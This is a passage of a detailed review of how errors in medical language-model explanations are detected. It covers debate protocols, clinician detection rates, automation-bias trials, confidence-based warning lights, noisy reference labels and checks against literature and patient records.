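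With this protocol, similarity on MedQA rose from 0.835 to 0.912 during the debate, and the share of contradictory steps fell from 11.7% to 9.8%. After the debate, at least two agents agreed on 99.6% of questions. Some of the increase in similarity could come from the shared format, but removing the protocol's labels reduced the overall effect by only 6% to 10%. The agents must also respond to each other's claims, which encourages them to repeat the same terms even if none of them has changed its position.

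The protocol did not make the answers more accurate. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary debate, by 2.4 points with Qwen on both question sets and by 6 points with Llama, although all these differences could be due to chance. Three agents that share the false rule about temperature could state it as a claim, cite the same supposed fact and agree with each other, and so get an excellent alignment score. The alignment measure correlated only weakly (0.26) with the ratings that three medically trained readers gave to 50 pairs of explanations.

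The protocol's more useful effect may be to make conflicts in the reasoning easier for a reader to see. Wang and Yang examined each system's 50 least aligned cases with a correct answer. On MedQA, agents relied on conflicting facts in two of the 50 cases in ordinary debates and 12 under the protocol. On MedThink-Bench, the counts were one and 15. They attribute the increase to the format, which exposes contradictions that vague prose would hide. Because each claim appears next to its supposed support, a clinician reading the debate can go straight to the disputed facts.

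## Review by clinicians

The automated checks described so far leave the final decision to a clinician. Ashoo (2026) notes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the Federation of State Medical Boards, a body of US medical regulators, holds physicians accountable for any harm that their use of AI causes. That policy assumes that physicians can recognise a wrong answer, but in controlled tests, doctors in training missed most of a model's errors, and wrong advice led some specialists to abandon right answers.

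### How often clinicians notice errors

*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) tested 137 general practice trainees from four Chinese hospitals. The researchers first had GPT-4o answer 386 questions from a Chinese exam for general practitioners and explain its answers. Two senior doctors judged every reply, and a third settled their disagreements. The doctors found 87 replies with naturally occurring errors, 74 with a wrong answer and 13 with a right answer but a flawed explanation.

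The trainees then judged whether each of a set of these replies was correct, incorrect or uncertain. Half of the replies were incorrect. The trainees worked in supervised groups so that they could not look anything up. Their accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The median trainee accepted 86% of the correct replies and 74% of the incorrect ones.

The paper treats a right reply as the signal to detect, so its 86% hit rate is the share of right replies that trainees accepted, and its 74% false alarm rate is the share of wrong replies they accepted. If the task is to detect errors, the trainees had a sensitivity of 26% and a false alarm rate of 14%, because they rejected 26% of the wrong replies and 14% of the right ones.

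The researchers summarised the trainees' ability with the sensitivity index *d*′, which comes from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every reply gives the reader some impression of correctness. These impressions follow one bell curve for right replies and another for wrong ones, and the reader accepts any reply above a personal cut-off. The index is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

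*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of right replies accepted, *F* is the share of wrong replies accepted, and *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area below it. With the median rates, *z*(0.86) is 1.08 and *z*(0.74) is 0.64, so *d*′ is 0.44. The paper reports a mean of 0.39, probably because it averaged the index over individual trainees. A reader who cannot tell right from wrong scores 0, and one who accepts 86% of right replies and only 14% of wrong ones scores 2.16.

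The index *d*′ measures a reader's ability to tell right replies from wrong ones, separately from their leniency. The trainees were lenient, accepting about 80% of all replies although half were wrong. But even with the best possible cut-off, a *d*′ of 0.39 gives an accuracy of only about 58% on a balanced set. With a stricter standard, they would have caught more errors but also rejected more right replies. The paper found that frequent users of AI applied stricter standards, but this is not evidence that they were better at telling right replies from wrong ones.

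If both bell curves have the same width, a *d*′ of 0.39 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.61, about the same as the estimate for GPT-4o's stated confidence on exam questions. Review at this level of accuracy would be a poor filter in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of the replies are wrong. If 50 of 1,000 replies were wrong, a reader with the trainees' median rates would object to 13 wrong replies and 133 right ones.

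These trainees had an average age of 26, and 35% had never used AI. The researchers also excluded five questionnaires "with all correct answers". This could refer to trainees who got perfect scores or to trainees who marked every reply as correct. Under either reading, including them would change the average accuracy by less than two points.

Junior clinicians also missed most errors in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. According to Ashoo, they caught 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. Detection was no better when the clinical stakes were higher, so a hospital cannot assume that doctors will check the riskiest advice more carefully. Determining whether these clinicians were unable to recognise the errors or reluctant to object would also require knowing how often they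 rejected correct information.

Radiologists did much better on a different kind of error. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues, who added omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions to 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. Many of these errors are visible in the report itself, unlike a false medical premise.

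Ashoo, a physician, points out that verifying a model's recommendation may require a doctor to read the relevant studies and rebuild the whole argument, and asks how much work the model then saves. A doctor who is already sure of the answer can check the model's explanation quickly, but also has the least need for it.

### What wrong advice does to decisions

A doctor who overlooks an error may still make the right decision by working through the case independently. A trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured how often doctors fail to do this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

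The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, with optional access to GPT-4o's recommendations and to conventional medical resources. Half of the physicians received unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

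The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the leading diagnosis alone fell from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the advice offered to the second group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered vignettes, the unadjusted drop on the other three was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

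The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent automation bias. Ashoo writes that the training made no difference to the bias, but every participant had taken it, so the trial cannot show how untrained physicians would have done. It also had no group without advice, so it does not show that these physicians would have been better off without a model.

Beginners can be steered much further. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to answer exam-style questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. According to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026), the students had not yet begun their main clinical rotations, each answered 25 questions, and the misleading explanations often used accurate premises to support a false conclusion.

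| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Wrong answers that matched the misleading option | Mean confidence (scale of 1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 25% | 1.42 |
| Correct | 23% | 30% | 1.90 |
| Misleading | 9% | 70% | 1.92 |

Both kinds of explanation made the students more confident. When the explanations were misleading, the students were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so a supervisor could not have used their confidence to find the mistakes.

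Teng and colleagues conclude that the harm from false explanations outweighs the benefit from correct ones, but their trial cannot settle this. Based on the figures in the table, the option that the misleading explanations promoted drew about 20% of all answers in the group without explanations and 64% in the misled group. Correct explanations raised the share choosing the right option by only two percentage points. Students who trusted AI explanations in general should have followed both kinds, so the misleading ones probably pointed to a particular option much more clearly. The questions were also too hard for these students, whose unaided accuracy was close to guessing. The trial is still good evidence that a persuasive falsehood can steer beginners.

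### Whether an explanation helps the reader

An explanation could help doctors catch a wrong diagnosis by exposing a weak step in the reasoning, or it could make the diagnosis more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists and errors GPT-4 had made. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

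| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right diagnosis followed, explanation right | Right diagnosis followed, explanation wrong | Wrong diagnosis followed, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

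Only the step-by-step format gave a statistically significant gain. Spitzer and colleagues attribute it to radiologists being better able to assess GPT-4's output and override its errors. If so, radiologists should have followed wrong diagnoses less often with step-by-step reasoning than with a bare diagnosis, but the rates were almost the same (last column).

Part of the gain must have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps. The researchers tried to control for this in two ways. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct. But when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the format had no significant effect. They note that this restriction removes the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

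The list of five diagnoses protected radiologists least when GPT-4's first choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete, which discourages readers from considering diagnoses that aren't on it. However, the formats produced different errors, and few of them. The step-by-step format was 80% accurate on 20 cases, so it gave four wrong diagnoses. Radiologists were also counted as following GPT-4 whenever their diagnosis matched its own, even if they would have made the same mistake alone.

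Cases with a correct diagnosis better show whether radiologists detect wrong reasoning. In the step-by-step group, radiologists followed 94.0% of correct diagnoses that had a wrong explanation and 90.8% of those that had a right one. They seem to have judged the diagnosis and paid little attention to whether the explanation was sound. This does not harm the current patient, but a doctor who also accepts a false rule, such as the one about pregnancy tests, could apply it to the next patient.

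Experience affects how readers use an explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady under wrong advice, while medical students deferred to it more than physicians did. Orson Xu, the lead author, suggests that experts compare an explanation with what they already know, while others may treat it as part of the evidence.

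Even the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. A clinic can act on this finding without new technology by asking doctors to record a diagnosis before the model's reply appears.

Earlier research is similarly mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two studies from 2023. In a vignette trial by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors. By contrast, the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The review associates over-reliance with highly reassuring explanations and time pressure.

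### Specialists and errors that nobody planted

Trainees and junior clinicians have the lowest detection rates, and may lack the knowledge to recognise an error. Specialists know more, but do not always use that knowledge to resist wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology, only three of them residents. Each physician answered 16 exam-style questions alone and could change each answer after seeing one from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. CORA ran on the open model Llama 4 Scout, and the researchers did not plant its errors.

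The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts in the paper also allow a separate calculation for right and wrong advice.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before seeing it | Physicians right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

CORA was right seven times in eight, so the benefit easily outweighed the harm. At these rates, its answers would have to be wrong about 47% of the time to lower the physicians' average accuracy. A system can therefore make physicians more accurate overall even if they are poor at catching its mistakes, and a study that reports only the average will not show those mistakes.

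In a small sample of decisions, physicians who had answered correctly kept their answer against wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). When a cited source seemed to support the advice, they kept their answer in only eight of 23.

The table is also relevant to whether planted errors are a fair test. Before seeing any advice, the physicians correctly answered 52% of the questions CORA would get wrong and 73% of those it would get right, so their errors overlapped with CORA's more than they would by chance (a correlation of about 0.15). A model's natural errors are more common on questions that people also find hard. A researcher who plants an error in an easy case gives the doctor a better chance of noticing it.

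Planted errors can also be harder to spot than natural ones, because the researcher can design them to persuade. In the student trial, the most persuasive misleading explanations led 82% of students to choose the promoted option, compared with 42% for the less persuasive ones. The size of the effect in such trials therefore depends partly on the skill of whoever wrote the errors. Studies that use a model's own mistakes avoid this problem, but they cover only that model's mistakes, and the models used, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, are no longer leading ones. A newer model would make fewer errors, but they might be harder to notice.

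All these studies used written cases, exam questions or simulated encounters, and mistakes could be easier or harder to correct in practice. A real doctor who reads that the young woman has gastroenteritis can press on her abdomen, order an ultrasound or ask her to return the next day. Each could correct the mistake even if the doctor never noticed the false rule. However, the physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette, which many clinics cannot offer. Some studies also made half of the advice wrong, whereas a doctor who sees one wrong reply in 50 has less reason to stay alert. The vignette results show that doctors can fail to catch errors under fairly favourable conditions, but they give no estimate of how many patients would receive the wrong treatment.

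### A warning signal from several models

A general warning that AI makes mistakes seems to have little effect on whether readers defer to it. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three deliberately ambiguous cases. The students then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had rejected. They switched in 15.9% of cases with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one. Students rarely switched even without the warning, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer, so there was little deference for it to reduce. Both diagnoses were also plausible, so a switch was not necessarily a mistake.

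Warnings about specific recommendations improved physicians' diagnostic scores in one randomized trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six vignettes with or without a warning system. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for three of the vignettes. The physicians with the warning system scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

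The system displayed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and gave each recommendation a confidence rating and a traffic light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the rating was the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. One of these three models had also produced the advice, so the rating was not fully independent of it.

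The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's test accuracy were 85%, for example, an average of 90% would give an orange light.

| Recommendation | Ratings by the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 97%, 92%, 96% | 95% | Orange |
| Error that all three recognise | 40%, 50%, 60% | 50% | Red |
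| Error that only one recognises | 95%, 95%, 50% | 80% | Red |
| Error that all three share | 95%, 90%, 97% | 94% | Orange |

In this invented example, low confidence from one model is enough to trigger a red light. But when all three models share an error, the wrong answer gets the same colour as the right one. If all three were completely confident in the wrong answer, the light would be green, which might lead a doctor to drop a justified objection.

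It is not known whether the signal works on errors that all the models share. The trial used deliberately inserted errors, so at least some of the raters could probably recognise them, much as a model can often recognise a mistake it has written on request. A proper test would collect errors that all three models make unprompted and compare physicians' decisions with and without the signal. It would also need to include correct answers that get a red light, since those could lead physicians to reject good advice.

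The 7.6-point benefit is also hard to attribute to either part of the system, because everyone in the treatment group saw both the traffic light and the figure for test accuracy. The students' indifference to a general disclaimer suggests that the traffic light mattered more, but a test accuracy figure is more informative than a disclaimer. The benefit is an average over sound and flawed recommendations, and the score covers more than whether physicians rejected wrong diagnoses. The registered scoring scheme, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, awards up to 18 points for the leading diagnosis and smaller amounts for alternatives, findings for and against them, and next steps. The lower end of the interval is 1.4 points, so the true benefit could be small.

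### Experts as the reference standard

Researchers also use clinicians' verdicts to score other detectors, including the judge models that grade explanations. If the clinicians disagree or miss errors, their mistakes affect a detector's measured performance.

In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had five clinicians score language models' explanations of their predictions. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital or be readmitted within 30 days, using either structured data, such as test results, or the discharge summary. The clinicians gave each explanation three scores from 1 to 5. The table shows the clinicians' agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters.

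| Prediction and data | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, structured data | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Readmission, structured data | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Death, discharge summary | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Readmission, discharge summary | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Averaged over the four tasks, kappa was 0.63 for accuracy and safety but 0.46 for reasoning and completeness. The experts agreed least about the quality that a detector of wrong reasoning is meant to measure. Some of the low agreement may be a statistical effect, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all scores are alike and raters would often agree by chance. The explanations with a kappa of 0.26 had a mean reasoning score of 4.14 and a standard deviation of only 0.67.

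Experts differ on how serious an error is, and one doctor may call an answer incomplete while another considers it unsafe. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites a study in which evaluators agreed only moderately on the type of a hallucination and its clinical risk.

Several experts can overlook the same error, so high agreement does not guarantee a correct verdict. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to score 1,200 replies to simulated patients' questions about their scans. A score of 3 meant accurate and complete, 2 ambiguous or incomplete, and 1 a clinically significant error. In one case, GPT-4o mini summarised a report as showing no serious fractures, although the report described four broken ribs and a dislocated hip. The radiologists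 gave this reply 2, 3 and 3, so a majority vote would have labelled it accurate and complete.

The model Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored the same replies and written reasons for its scores. The three radiologists and a senior colleague reviewed those reasons when they settled disagreements. In the case of the broken ribs, the contradiction was easy to see once the three radiologists had read Gemini's reasons, and they all changed their scores to 1.

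The review covered 65 replies on which the experts had disagreed. Their agreement rose from 0.126 to 0.846 on a measure similar to kappa, and they adopted Gemini's score in about nine out of ten cases. Shin and colleagues present this as evidence that a model can make experts more consistent. The case of the broken ribs shows that Gemini can expose real errors, but the experts may have deferred to it in other cases. If so, automation bias could affect the reference standard. For the same reason, Gemini's 90.5% agreement with the final verdicts is not an independent measure of its accuracy. Researchers could test for deference by including some false objections to sound replies and counting how many the experts accept.

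### How wrong labels lower a detector's score

Mistakes in the reference standard usually make a good detector look worse. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled wrong that are really right, and *b* the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong. For a random pair of one answer labelled wrong and one labelled right, there are three possibilities:

- Both labels are true, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The detector ranks the pair correctly with a probability equal to its true AUROC.
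- Both labels are false, with probability *ab*. The pair is then reversed, and the probability is 1 minus the true AUROC.
- One label is false, so both answers are really right or both are really wrong. The detector has no basis for ranking them, and the probability is 0.5.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

If every label is true, the measured and true values are equal. As mistakes accumulate, the measured value moves towards 0.5.

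Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.85, and a panel reviews 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The panel overlooks 10% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones. It therefore labels 135 answers wrong, of which 90 are wrong and 45 are right, so *a* is 45/135, or 0.33. It labels the other 865 answers right, but ten of them are wrong, so *b* is 10/865, or 0.01. The measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.66 × 0.35, or about 0.73.

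The same panel does more damage when the model under test is better.

| Answers really wrong, per 1,000 | Labelled wrong | Share of those really right | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 305 | 11% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 135 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 20 | 67 | 73% | 0.59 |

The detector and the panel are equally good in every row. But when only 20 answers are wrong, the panel's false objections outnumber the real errors, and a useful detector looks little better than guessing. Some weak results for detectors on strong models may therefore be due to faulty labels, although the formula cannot show how many.

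The formula assumes that the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores. If fluent prose makes both the panel and the detector more likely to accept wrong reasoning, they will miss the same errors, and the measured AUROC can be too high. It can also be too high when experts see a model's objections before giving their verdicts and researchers then score that model against those verdicts.

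A second review of the labels can correct much of the error in the measured AUROC with little extra work. In the last row of the table, new experts would need to recheck only the 67 answers labelled wrong. If they relabelled the 49 that were really right, the measured AUROC would return to about 0.85. They should recheck all 67 without seeing the detector's scores. If they reviewed only the labels that disagreed with those scores, every correction would improve the detector's measured performance.

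## Checks that go beyond the text

A clinician who doubts a claim in a model's explanation can look it up in a medical textbook or in the patient's record. With some models, researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes as it writes. Each of these checks can expose errors that can't be found by reading the explanation alone, but none reliably shows whether the facts, even if true, justify the diagnosis.

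### Checking claims against published sources

To check an explanation against the literature, a language model usually splits it into individual claims, a search program looks for passages relevant to each one, and a judge model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by those passages. In the gastroenteritis reply about the young woman, one claim would be that a temperature below 38 °C excludes appendicitis. A surgical textbook would contradict it, even if the model that wrote the reply and every model that reviewed it had learned the same false rule.

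Looking up a citation can also show that the cited study doesn't exist. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined references that models supplied on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. GPT invented 27% of its references and Grok invented 50%. Many of the invented references had plausible authors, familiar journal titles and consistent page numbers, so only a database search could distinguish them from real ones.

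An invented reference is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references on an orthopaedic exam, and did so with both right and wrong answers.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automated system that writes medical questions and checks whether the sources a model cites support its statements. Its judgments matched a consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. In Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, the researchers report that 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with access to retrieved documents were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

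*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions based on four clinical guidelines and told them to back their claims with word-for-word quotations. A simple program can confirm that a quotation appears in the guideline, but deciding whether it fully supports the claim still takes a judge.

In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two language models rated 100 outputs from systems that check biomedical claims. Agreement among the four was low, and one of the models rarely reached the same verdict as either student. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary ones.

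Recent models can score much better, depending on what counts as support. *Claim-Level Transparency Analysis of LLM-Generated Diagnostic Reports* tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on laboratory results from 36 patients. An automated checker found only 2.7% of 3,035 claims unsupported. But it searched for any scientific evidence, not just the model's own citations, and it put merely plausible claims in a middle category. The reports averaged about 21 claims, so even at this rate, about 44% of reports would contain at least one unsupported claim if those claims were spread randomly across reports.

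### Does outside information help on the same task?

In Pandit and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was better at spotting false medical answers when it also received the source text. However, the researchers gave the model the relevant passage, which a working system would have to find.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, avoided much of the search problem by looking up drugs by their codes. Their program found each drug's package insert and added its indications, doses and warnings to the prompt. The model, Qwen3-14B, reviewed the same 213 prescriptions with and without this information. It made at least one false statement in 19.7% of its reviews without the inserts and 4.7% with them. Anything that contradicted an insert counted as false, so the comparison favoured the version that had the inserts.

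| Reviewer | Faulty prescriptions caught, of 62 | Sound prescriptions flagged, of 151 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior pharmacists alone | 34 | 9 |
| Model with package inserts | 62 | 15 |
| Junior pharmacists with the model's alerts | 61 | 5 |

Each alert linked to evidence from an insert that the pharmacists could check, and they dismissed most of the false alarms. The faults were all inappropriate indications, wrong doses or duplicated treatments. None of the prescriptions contained a clinically significant drug interaction, so the study doesn't show whether the system would catch one.

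### Unsupported claims are often correct

A check against sources can also flag claims that are right. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, found support for only 60% to 65% of the claims that GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 made in medical assessments. Ashoo cites this as a sign of how much checking physicians would have to do, but the claims were about published trials, not patients. The models assessed 97 trials of mental health programmes for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design, conduct or reporting that could distort a trial's results.

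The models answered a standard set of questions about each trial and explained their answers. A program divided the trial report into overlapping passages of 1,400 characters and ranked them by the words they shared with the question, the answer and the explanation. GPT-5 then judged each answer using the top five passages and supplied a quotation to support its verdict.

The table compares GPT-5's accuracy with its rate of support. Accuracy here means agreement with human reviewers after the researchers merged the finer grades into two. The support rates come from subtracting the paper's reported gap from the accuracy.

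| What GPT-5 assessed | Accuracy | Judgments with support |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 98% | 81% |
| Departures from the planned treatment | 94% | 60% |
| Missing data | 81% | 57% |
| Measurement of outcomes | 80% | 67% |
| Selective reporting | 95% | 62% |
| Overall risk of bias | 100% | 63% |

GPT-5's overall judgments all matched the reviewers', but 37% of them lacked support. If the reviewers were right, flagging those 37% as errors would have produced only false alarms. GPT-5's judgments on the measurement of outcomes were less accurate than those on selective reporting, but more of them had support.

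Some support was probably missing only because the search didn't find it. The judge found less support when it was given one or three passages than when it was given five, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that matching words can miss a paraphrase. The models could also answer "no information", which a few passages can't confirm because the information may be elsewhere in the report. The results also depended on the judge, with GPT-3.5 finding less support than GPT-5 on most topics.

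Lack of support may still indicate that a model is weaker overall. When the researchers set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, its support fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and its accuracy from 89.5% to 77.7%.

### True claims that do not justify the conclusion

An explanation can also pass every claim check and still reach the wrong diagnosis. Here is a version of the gastroenteritis reply without the false rule about temperature.

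| Claim | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She has abdominal pain and has vomited twice | Patient's record | Supported |
| Her temperature is 37.8 °C | Patient's record | Supported |
| Gastroenteritis often causes vomiting and abdominal pain | Textbook | Supported |
| Gastroenteritis can cause a slight fever | Textbook | Supported |
| Most patients with gastroenteritis recover at home | Textbook | Supported |
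| She has gastroenteritis and can go home | None | Not addressed |

The first five claims are true, but they don't justify the last. Appendicitis also causes pain, vomiting and slight fever, and the reply omits that her pain is low on the right side. The "not addressed" verdict doesn't help, because a correct diagnosis of appendicitis would get the same verdict. Before the operation, nobody could have learned what was wrong with her from a textbook or her record.

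Choosing between two diagnoses requires a comparison. If *F* stands for the findings, *G* for gastroenteritis and *A* for appendicitis, then

*P*(*G* | *F*) / *P*(*A* | *F*) = [*P*(*G*) / *P*(*A*)] × [*P*(*F* | *G*) / *P*(*F* | *A*)].

The textbook claims in the reply cover how well the findings fit gastroenteritis, but omit how well they fit appendicitis and how common each disease is. Suppose gastroenteritis is four times as common as appendicitis among similar patients, but only 2% of patients with gastroenteritis have this full set of findings, including the site of the pain, compared with 50% of patients with appendicitis. The odds of gastroenteritis relative to appendicitis are then 4 × 0.02/0.50, or 0.16, so appendicitis is about six times as likely.

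Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, classified 37 wrong answers that OpenAI's o1 gave to MedQA questions. In 11 of them, o1 gave too much weight to minor findings and too little to important ones. In one case, about a 76-year-old man with lung cancer, o1 focused on his asbestos exposure and the thickened patches on the lining of his lungs, and neglected his weight loss, anaemia and long history of heavy smoking. Comparing each of these findings with the vignette would not reveal the error, because the man had them all.

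Ashoo similarly argues that a physician can fairly easily confirm that a cited study contains a particular result. It takes more work to check whether the model ignored the study's limitations or applied it to the wrong kind of patient, and more still to judge whether several studies together justify a recommendation. He notes that there is little direct evidence on how well physicians catch mistakes in that final judgment when all the citations are accurate.

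### Checking text against the patient's record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a summary of a hospital stay against the patient's other notes. Llama 3.1 70B splits both the summary and the notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, a search program retrieves up to 50 statements from the notes, and the same model labels the summary statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

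According to one summary, also written by Llama, doctors intubated a 77-year-old man because of worsening septic shock. The reason is medically plausible, and nothing in the summary contradicts it. But the nursing notes show that he was intubated for a procedure, so the system labelled the statement "not supported". This kind of error matters for clinical reasoning because the event was real and only the stated cause was wrong.

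The researchers tested the system on 100 intensive care patients from one Boston hospital. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference standard. On summaries written by the model, the system's best agreement with this standard was 92.7% for whole sentences and 88.8% for single claims. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* reports 93.2% agreement for the final version, published in *NEJM AI*, compared with at most 88.5% between clinicians.

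That comparison favours the system, because matching a majority is easier than matching one other person. If at least two of three raters agree on every statement and *p* is the average agreement between pairs, then

average agreement with the majority = (1 + *p*) / 2.

| Unit, in summaries written by the model | Agreement between pairs of clinicians | Estimated agreement of a clinician with the majority | System's agreement with the majority |
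|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |
| Single claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |

By this estimate, the system in the 2025 preprint was about as good as the average clinician on sentences and worse on single claims. The estimate slightly favors the clinicians, since each one's label helped form the majority. But the system's figures are also the best from many settings that the researchers tried on the same patients.

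High overall agreement also hides how hard it is to identify unsupported claims. When at least one of the three clinicians labelled a claim from a model's summary "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. The figure would have been 33% if one clinician had always disagreed with the other two. The clinicians were therefore almost never unanimous that a claim lacked support, so the reference standard is least reliable for the errors that matter most.

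Splitting the text into claims can also create errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said they showed no evidence of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. The model turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had ruled out the eye infection, which it cannot detect. *FactEHR*, a test using 2,168 clinical notes, found large differences between models at this step. Llama-3, for example, produced fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini.

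### Omissions and faulty records

Checking only the statements in a summary cannot reveal what the summary leaves out. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare 450 model-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, then look for relevant statements in the transcripts that were missing from the notes.

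| Error | Total | Could change diagnosis or treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the note without support in the transcript | 191 | 84 |
| Relevant sentence in the transcript missing from the note | 1,712 | 286 |

Among the errors that could change a patient's care, omissions outnumbered unsupported sentences by more than three to one. A check of only the sentences in the notes would have missed most of these errors.

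*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes an automated check for omissions. Clinicians first list the key facts a summary should contain, then several language models vote on whether each one is there. The vote agreed closely with a panel of seven physicians (kappa 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert). Someone still has to choose the key facts for each patient.

The record itself may be wrong. Chung and colleagues warn that their system treats everything in the record as true, including misdiagnoses, old information copied forward and errors that a later note corrects. In the invented vignette, if a nurse had entered another patient's pregnancy test result, a check against the record would have confirmed the wrong result.

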